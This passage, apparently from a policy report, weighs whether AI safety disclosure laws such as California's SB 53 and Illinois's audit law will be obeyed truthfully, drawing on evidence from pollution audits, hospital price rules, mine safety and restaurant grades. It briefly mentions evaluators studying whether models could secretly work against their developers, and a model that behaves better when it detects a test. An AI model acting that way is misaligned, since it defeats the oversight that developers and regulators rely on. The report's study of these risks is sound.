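The city did little to find out which employers were covered. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Operators on the city's complaint line misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, which never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore little evidence that employers were obeying the law.

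City officials had also reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same postings and identified at least 17 potential problems, though these were not legal findings. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help officials decide whether an employer that has posted nothing is exempt.

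This problem is smaller for safety frameworks under SB 53, because outsiders can identify most of the companies required to have one. Borderline cases are less certain, since developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used and private companies may not publish their revenue.

Null compliance is much more serious for incident reports. A developer that files nothing may have had no reportable incidents, missed one, read the definition narrowly or concealed one, and the Office of Emergency Services can't tell which. The public can't see which companies have filed. A missing summary of risk from internal use is also ambiguous, because SB 53 requires developers to summarize "any assessment" and a company may have made none.

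### Supply-chain statements

Two laws against forced labour resemble SB 53 more closely in form. They require companies above a certain size to publish a statement about how they deal with a serious risk, but let each company decide what to do about it.

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide receipts. Shen and colleagues describe its purpose as helping consumers make informed decisions. Each company must disclose to what extent, if any, it checks its supply chain for slavery and trafficking, audits suppliers, requires certificates from them, trains staff and holds them accountable. A company that does none of this can comply by saying so. The Attorney General can ask a court to order a company to publish the required disclosures but can't seek a fine under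 the act.

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken against modern slavery, though a company may state that it has taken none. The government can ask a court to order publication, but the section sets no fine for a missing statement. In 2019, the government-commissioned Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act reported an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered weren't complying at all. The estimate is rough, partly because the government had no complete list of the companies covered.

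Experience with these laws shows that many companies will fail to publish required disclosures even when a few sentences would be enough to comply. SB 53 requires more, since a developer can't comply by writing that it does nothing about catastrophic risk, but it also imposes fines for violations.

### What the comparison shows

| Law and enforcer | Clarity of duty | Maximum sanction | Visibility of a breach | Number regulated | Share that filed |
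|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results, FDA | High since 2017 | Over $10,000 per trial per day | High: the registry shows most overdue trials | 4,209 trials due by September 2019 | 41% on time and 64% in all (2019); about 70% in all (2026) |
| Hospital prices in 2021, CMS | Fairly high | $300 a day | Fairly high, though files can be hard to find | About 5,900 hospitals | 70% |
| Hospital prices in 2022, CMS | Fairly high | $300 to $5,500 a day | Fairly high | About 5,900 hospitals | 88% |
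| Hiring audits, New York City | Low: coverage depends on how the employer uses the tool | $1,500 per violation per day | Low | Unknown | 18 of 391 employers; true rate unknown |
| Supply-chain statements, California and UK | High on publishing, low on content | Court order | Medium: statements are public, but it is hard to know who owes one | Thousands | About 60% (UK, 2019) |
| SB 53 frameworks, California Attorney General | High on publishing, low on content | $1 million per violation | High for well-known developers | About five to eight | All five companies that Brookings names |
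| SB 53 incident reports, California Attorney General | Exact deadlines, but one vague category | $1 million per violation | Very low | The same companies, plus smaller developers that face no penalty | Unknown |

The size of the maximum fine doesn't explain the differences in compliance between these laws. Kong and Ji counted a hospital's price file no matter how late it was posted, so the fairest comparison is with the 64% of trials that had reported results at all. In 2021, a slightly larger share of hospitals had posted prices, although their maximum daily fine was about 3% of the maximum for an overdue trial. CMS hadn't yet fined any hospitals, and DeVito and colleagues had found no apparent enforcement by the FDA.

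This is consistent with Becker's model, because a large fine has no expected cost if officials never impose it. But in each case where researchers could estimate a rate, more than half of the sponsors or hospitals eventually filed something, and very few would have done so if fear of fines were their only motive. Many must have filed out of duty, habit, concern for their reputation or a lawyer's caution, and some may have expected enforcement to become stricter.

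Compliance rose faster when officials contacted those who had broken the rule. Hospital compliance rose by 17 points in a year, while CMS was sending warnings and imposing its first fines. Trial reporting improved by perhaps seven points in more than six years, under a regulator that relied mainly on the threat of fines and, later, reminders. This supports the top-down view that a regulator's resources and commitment matter, but doesn't prove it, because a hospital has to post one set of prices, while a sponsor has to prepare separate results for every trial.

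Requiring public disclosure also makes compliance measurable, but doesn't ensure it. The registry showed which trials were overdue, and more than a third of them still had no results in 2019. By then, the FDA's regulation had settled which trials the law covered, so clear wording wasn't enough either.

The cases are too few, and hospitals and trial sponsors differ in too many other ways, to separate the effects of clarity, fines, visibility and the number of regulated organisations. Kong and Ji's comparison within one law is therefore better evidence about fines than any comparison between laws. The cases may also make disclosure laws look worse than they are, because auditors tend to investigate compliance with laws that people already think are failing. For instance, the HHS Office of Inspector General chose to audit hospitals after media reports that they were slow to comply.

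### Whether a handful of AI developers would behave differently

Frontier developers will probably do better at filing required disclosures than hospitals or trial sponsors have. The largest trial sponsors reported far more reliably than small ones, and every large frontier developer has lawyers who can track deadlines. There are also so few frontier developers that one official could check all their websites in a morning. CMS had to monitor thousands of hospitals and, according to GAO, lacked the resources to check all their data. Journalists and watchdog groups already read AI companies' safety documents closely, so they would quickly report a missing framework.

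California's law on training data, AB 2013, is a direct test involving some of the same companies. Shen and colleagues note that the law names no enforcement agency, and that the state would probably have to rely on a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still posted the required summaries, while xAI instead sued to block the law.

Anthropic tried to address every item in the law in its summary, while OpenAI posted a short, general description and Google a brief statement covering all its generative AI services. Shen and colleagues point out that a fuller disclosure could help someone sue the company over copyright or privacy, so a developer may decide that a vague summary, or none, is safer. The companies' conduct looks much like that of the hospitals that posted a file but left out some prices.

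AI developers may comply no better, since many of the organisations that broke the older laws were also large and well advised. Companies that missed the deadline for a trial were especially likely to stay silent, which suggests that legal expertise can help companies judge when it is safe not to file. A frontier developer also has more to lose from an embarrassing disclosure than a hospital has from publishing a price, and SB 53's maximum fine is tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue.

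The good record on frameworks doesn't rule out this view. If each of the five companies independently had an 88% chance of filing, the same as hospitals in 2022, all five would file about half the time. Even at 70% each, all five would file about one time in six. Five successes are therefore too few to show that frontier developers are more reliable than hospitals. Most of these companies had also published their frameworks before SB 53 required them.

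Still, the arguments for expecting better compliance are fairly convincing for public documents, because a framework takes little effort to post and its absence would be obvious. They are much weaker for confidential filings, because outsiders can't see whether a developer has filed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily disclosed incidents in 2026, which is a good sign, but some of those incidents involved other organisations that might have discovered and publicised them anyway. An incident confined to a developer's own computers would be easier to hide.

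California could reduce this problem by requiring every large frontier developer to state each quarter either that it had filed the required reports or that, after a reasonable search, it had found nothing to report. Failing to submit this statement would then be a clear breach, and a knowingly false one could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. New York's disclosure statements, due to begin in 2027, will give officials a list of companies that accept they are covered. With either measure, officials would know which companies to question, but not whether those companies had looked hard enough for incidents.

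## Whether outside checks make disclosures truthful

A developer can file every required report on time and still give a false account of what it did. If a developer writes in a transparency report that staff tested a model for biological risks before release, hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether they did. California relied on whistleblowers, public scrutiny and penalties for false statements to keep such reports truthful, while Illinois decided to require audits. Experience with pollution and corporate fraud suggests that someone needs to check companies' own reports, but that an audit may add little if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

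### What companies report about their own pollution

American factories report their own toxic releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes. The inventory covers more than 21,000 sites, according to ProPublica. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors didn't always show similar reductions.

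This doesn't prove that any particular factory lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from sites that don't have to report. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also used Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural collections of numbers, in which about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. If the monitors' readings follow a similar declining pattern, honest emissions reports should too. The test can direct officials to suspicious figures without a site visit, but it would be little use for safety frameworks, which contain few numbers.

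Errors in self-reported data can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica's journalists once found what appeared to be dangerous emissions that regulators had ignored, then discovered that none of it was true. An outside check can therefore also protect an honest company.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to design an outside check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

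Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

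Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned about half of the plants to a scheme with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
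- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those rechecks. The least accurate quarter earned about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

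The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges recheck a sample of those plants too, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. They could then compare auditors' reports under each system with a second team's findings at the same plants.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Difference |
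|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old scheme, auditors reported dust and smoke particle levels between 75% and 100% of the legal limit at 73% of plants, but rechecks found levels in that range at only 19%. The auditors seem to have invented figures that showed compliance by a believable margin.

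Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them than at plants under the old system. Because the same firms did both kinds of audit, differences in competence can't explain the result. This supports the top-down view that lawmakers can change people's behavior by changing the rules they work under. The old system also fits Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, since it had certified auditors and annual reports but gave officials little reliable information.

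About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

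Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%. Honest audits might change AI developers' conduct less, because SB 53's maximum fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release.

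The experiment has other limits. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. About 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in the first year, so better auditors didn't make companies more willing to file. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started colluding with auditors.

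### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In Gujarat, researchers could find false reports by measuring the same chimney again. Corporate fraud is harder to measure, and outsiders often learn of it only when someone comes forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed them. An earlier version of the paper gave these shares:

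| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Journalists | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

Employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, and more than three times as many as the SEC, the main federal regulator of financial markets. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access to information and partly to incentives to reveal it. American law can give whistleblowers part of the money recovered from frauds against the government, and these rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Concern for reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists.

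The study couldn't count frauds that nobody discovered, or those that executives never attempted because they expected an auditor to notice, so its figures don't show that auditors are useless. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the oversight of company accounts, also seems to have made a difference. People whose job was to detect fraud found 35% of the cases before the Act and slightly more than half afterwards.

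### Who checks AI developers

Checks on AI developers differ in who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker sees and who controls what the public reads.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who can edit the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, no required audit | The developer, if it uses anyone | Left to the developer | Whatever the developer allows | The developer writes its own report and may redact it |
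| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | Unredacted material | The developer may redact the public copy; officials get the full report |
| Whistleblowers under SB 53 | Employees decide for themselves | No reward beyond their salary | Whatever they see at work | Nobody edits a report to the Attorney General; the developer handles internal ones |
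| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear; Anthropic asks for financial independence | Nearly what its own risk staff see | METR writes it; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power and tools | Agreed material and mainly pre-approved staff | The assessors write it; OpenAI can seek redactions |

A developer that uses no outside evaluator can comply with California's SB 53 by saying so. If it hires one, it can summarize the evaluator's involvement in its own words. The Attorney General could sue over a materially false summary, but would first need some reason to suspect the summary is false, which would most likely come from an employee.

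Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's independence rules don't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and thinks an unfavourable report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. Such a report would then reduce the firm's expected fees for the following year by $400,000.

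Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General will see more than the public does. They receive the full audit report, according to the National Law Review, so a developer can't use redactions to hide a finding from them. This helps only if the auditor included the finding in the report. Gujarat's regulator also received every audit report, but it barely reviewed them because it was sure they were inaccurate.

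Audits in Illinois may be more reliable, because only a few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and each would lose a great deal if the public caught it approving a false account. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors in such concentrated markets have better incentives, but noted that American experience shows these incentives aren't enough without oversight.

**Whistleblowers.** An employee who knows that a team skipped a test can report it without being granted access. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for its whistleblower protections and weakened them. A software engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. It may not protect an engineer who is worried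 about a dangerous model but can't identify a broken rule.

SB 53's protections don't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a skipped test may have less protection than one who tells the state. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, OpenAI's other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

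**METR at Anthropic.** On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

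Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence can at least learn whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already tells them this. It says that, unless noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

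These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic entered its arrangement with METR voluntarily.

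**OpenAI's assessors.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are considerably narrower:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in a single large training run.
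- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and choose which employees they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no agreed standards for such work yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

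Apollo's terms show how much such details matter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning from a monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

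Zvi points out that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They could still reveal dangerous behaviour that the company's tests missed, which may matter more for safety. But they are a poor substitute for a compliance audit and would probably not have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI reviewed its risk tiers before releasing GPT-6 Astra. METR's broader access at Anthropic is better suited to such questions.

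### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

Critics of mandatory audits can object that very few people are qualified to do them and that nobody has agreed on what a good audit involves. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, and the problems they found would depend on where they had time to look.

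METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports this objection. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones. They acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the law had required the team to give a formal verdict on OpenAI's compliance, they might have had to base it on weak evidence.

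Without agreed standards, a mandatory audit could even do harm, because a developer could hire the least demanding auditor and then cite the audit as proof that it is safe. Edelman expects symbolic compliance to spread this way.

The shortage of auditors is real but may be less serious than it looks. Twenty full-time auditors for each of the five to eight companies under SB 53's heavier duties would come to at most 160 people, and Illinois has given developers until 2028 to find them. Some would need rare skills, but others could be ordinary security specialists or investigators.

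Auditors can do much of a compliance audit without scientific consensus. If a framework promises a particular test before every release, an auditor can compare the date of the results with the release date, look at the logs and interview the staff who ran it. It is much harder to judge whether the test was good enough to detect a dangerous model, or whether a developer kept a promise to test "as appropriate". Legislators could begin by requiring the easier checks and leave the harder judgements to evaluators such as METR until the methods improve.

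The Gujarat results suggest that hiring better experts won't be enough if the developer still chooses them. A state could instead choose the auditors itself and pay them with fees collected from developers. New York will collect such fees to fund its new office. Few organisations are qualified, so a state couldn't copy Gujarat's random assignment exactly, and each auditor would need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is this complex.

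There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment by assigning half of them to a different system. But from 2028, Illinois could recheck a random sample of the commitments that auditors had examined. A second team, chosen and paid by the state, would review the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the main problem is a lack of skill or agreed standards, each team should be the more lenient in about half of their disagreements. If the main problem is that auditors depend on their clients, the developers' auditors should be the more lenient in nearly all of them.

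For example, suppose the teams disagreed about 12 commitments. If each team were more lenient on six, that would suggest that the standards were unclear. If the developers' auditors were more lenient on 11, chance would be a poor explanation, because two equally strict teams would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. The state's team might also be too harsh, perhaps to justify its own work, so someone independent of both teams would need to review the disputed cases.

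## Whether required plans and disclosures change conduct

An auditor could correctly confirm that a developer had kept every promise in its framework even if its models were as dangerous as before. Top-down scholars expect a well-designed duty to plan and publish to make companies safer, but Edelman's account of symbolic compliance suggests that companies may mainly get better at producing documents. The best evidence comes from factories, food plants, mines and restaurants, where researchers can count the harm.

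### Regulating the plan

A government can tell a company which methods to use, limit the harm it causes, or require it to plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave its name to the third approach, in which the company must look for hazards, choose ways to control them and check that the controls work. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation is similar.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits risks where the harm is hard to measure, so officials can't easily enforce a limit, and where companies vary too much for one prescribed method to work for them all. Meat inspectors, for example, can't see bacteria on a carcass, and lab results may arrive after the meat has left the plant.

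Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to measure. The second condition also seems to hold, even though the handful of developers do similar work, because Coglianese and Lazer also count variation over time and AI developers' methods change quickly.

If a company gains from carrying out its plan, the law may need only to require the plan. A factory that maps its solvent use, for example, may discover waste, which it will cut without being told to. If a safeguard costs more than it saves, officials must also enforce the plan and be able to judge its quality. When they can't judge it, Coglianese and Lazer expect companies to write plans that keep their own costs low. California faces this risk because no official there can reject a weak framework.

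### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace the chemicals through their plants and plan reductions. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the company doesn't have to carry it out and the public can't read it. A cynical company could therefore comply with the law without changing its conduct.

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the other states as a comparison group. States with these laws already had lower releases before the laws took effect, and comparing totals would have been misleading, so Bennear used data that followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Releases fell more at plants under the planning laws, and those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its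 source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants elsewhere.

That average doesn't show how long the benefit lasted. Planning could reveal some cheap savings in the first year and few afterwards. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years, attributes a fall of 11% to 15% in releases to pollution-prevention programmes. A related paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found a much larger effect in states that adopted early (24%) than in those that adopted late (5%), and the best results from technical assistance and outreach. Both papers treat the programmes as largely voluntary, so they don't directly repeat Bennear's test, and a long-run average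 can still hide an effect that faded.

Reporting thresholds can make declines in releases look larger than they are. Suppose a plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 and its releases fall from 2,000 pounds to 1,800, it no longer has to report. The official record then shows a fall of 2,000 pounds, when the real fall was 200. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, estimate that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline that Massachusetts plants reported.

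SB 53's computing threshold could mislead in a similar way because it counts only the computing power used in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains from letting models use more computing power when they answer a question. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous while keeping it below the threshold, and official records would show fewer covered models even though risk had increased.

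Other planning schemes had weaker results. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those plants reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at plants without such systems, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. Boston's Charles River became much cleaner under a government initiative, but enforcement against polluters played a major part.

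Coglianese and Nash summarize a discussion among specialists, many of whom doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make large investments. For AI, this suggests that a required plan is more likely to get a developer to close a stray internet connection in a test environment than to hold back a valuable model for three months.

### Hazard plans in food and chemical plants

Since the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants have had to write hazard plans that resemble AI safety frameworks. A plant traces its product through every stage of processing and identifies the points where it can prevent contamination. It sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then checks that it stays within the limit, keeps records and corrects any failure.

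The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two plants had not fully analysed their hazards. Yet in the department's meat samples, salmonella had become about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, since the rules took effect.

Perhaps even a poor plan makes managers pay attention. But the department had also introduced limits on salmonella and begun testing for it, so plants may have responded more to the limits than to their own plans. Coglianese and Lazer warn that before-and-after figures can't separate such causes. SB 53 has no equivalent of the salmonella limit, so the meat results may make its prospects look better than they are.

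The Food and Drug Administration imposed similar duties on seafood processors but inspected them only once a year. In about half of these inspections, the production line the inspector had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could check only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't meet them.

Regulators want companies to use their inside knowledge in hazard planning, but companies also have an incentive to leave hazards out, and the ones only they know about are the easiest to omit. For instance, a developer's researchers might realise that a model behaves better when it detects a test, and outsiders reading the framework could not tell that this hazard had been left out.

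The rules on chemical accidents deal with a danger more like catastrophic AI risk. American regulators began developing them after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Since 1992, companies that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals have had to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the 1992 rule. The evidence that required plans change conduct is therefore weakest for catastrophic accidents, the harm most relevant to AI developers' safety frameworks.

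### Mine-safety records in financial reports

An accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, that requires mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their serious safety citations in those reports. The mine regulator had been publishing the same information online since 2000, so the clause only put it where investors and executives were more likely to see it.

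*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had this duty with 23,533 whose owners didn't, using data from 2002 to 2013. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a week fell by 13%, or roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

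Citations may have dropped because inspectors became more lenient with companies that now had more to lose from them. But minor citations, which companies didn't have to disclose, also fell, and leniency wouldn't explain the drop in injuries. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, and they responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. Public anger over Upper Big Branch may still have put more pressure on SEC-registered companies than on others, but the study is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures from food and chemicals.

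Investors probably supplied some of the pressure. When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also cut their holdings by more than twice as much as they did when the information appeared only on the regulator's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. But *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* found no significant investor response when petroleum companies' toxic releases became public, and concluded that state and local governments' use of the data was more likely the reason for any clean-up.

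Mine owners have to publish their citations, which readers can count and compare. California, by contrast, makes AI developers publish their plans but keeps their incident reports confidential, so investors can't use those reports to tell careful developers from careless ones.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

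The hospital result seemed to show that kitchens had become cleaner, not just that inspectors had become more generous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

Ho and colleagues had planned to measure hospital admissions in their own trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, but the numbers were too erratic for them to detect even a 20% improvement. They then returned to the Los Angeles data and extended it from the original five years to cover 1983 to 2009. Admissions there had peaked in 1994, four years before grading began, after one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks in Southern California. When they applied the original method to other Southern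 California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. Correcting a separate problem in the statistical model also made the Los Angeles effect disappear.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a clear decline in admissions relative to central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California wasn't significant. They suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too, for example if chains raised their standards across the region. But a regional outbreak that was dying out would produce the same pattern, and there is direct evidence of the outbreak, so the fall in admissions is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness.

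The other two findings are less in doubt, because Ho and colleagues neither re-examined nor disputed them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, also found that people respond to hygiene information when they see it while choosing a restaurant. Posting the scores cut intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second.

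### From a published framework to a safer model

According to Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, disclosure can change conduct when users receive information and act on it, and the company that disclosed it then responds. Their model case was Los Angeles's restaurant grades. All three steps seem to have happened there, since diners changed where they ate and restaurants' scores rose, but this doesn't prove that fewer people became ill.

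An AI framework that promises biological-weapons tests for every model would have to pass through the same three steps.

Diners can understand a restaurant's posted hygiene grade at a glance, but few of an AI developer's customers will read its safety framework, and vague promises or false reports could mislead those who do. Watchdog groups and journalists can pass on some of the information, but they also have trouble checking what happens inside the company.

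Getting customers to act on what they learn is probably the step most likely to fail. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant lowers their own risk of food poisoning. A software company that gives up the best coding model because its developer skipped a test for biological risks alone suffers the disadvantages of a worse product, while the benefit is spread over everyone a pandemic might have killed. Most customers therefore have little selfish reason to switch, even if they understand the framework. Governments, insurers and the developer's own staff have stronger reasons to act.

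For required plans and disclosures to change conduct, the developer has to notice outside pressure and find it easier to change its conduct than its wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project read OpenAI's documents and publicized its complaint, but OpenAI responded by promising to clarify the framework's wording.

A framework could also change a developer's conduct even if no outsider reads it. Writing one may force the developer to run a test it had neglected, and the result may alarm its managers. Coglianese and Lazer expect planning to help in this way, and the Massachusetts law may have worked this way too, since the public couldn't read the plans. This effect depends on managers wanting to know the result and being willing to pay to fix the problem.

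### Measuring the effect on catastrophic risk

Researchers can't simply repeat Bennear's study for AI. Factories release chemicals every year, but catastrophes from frontier models aren't yearly events that researchers can count to check for a decline.

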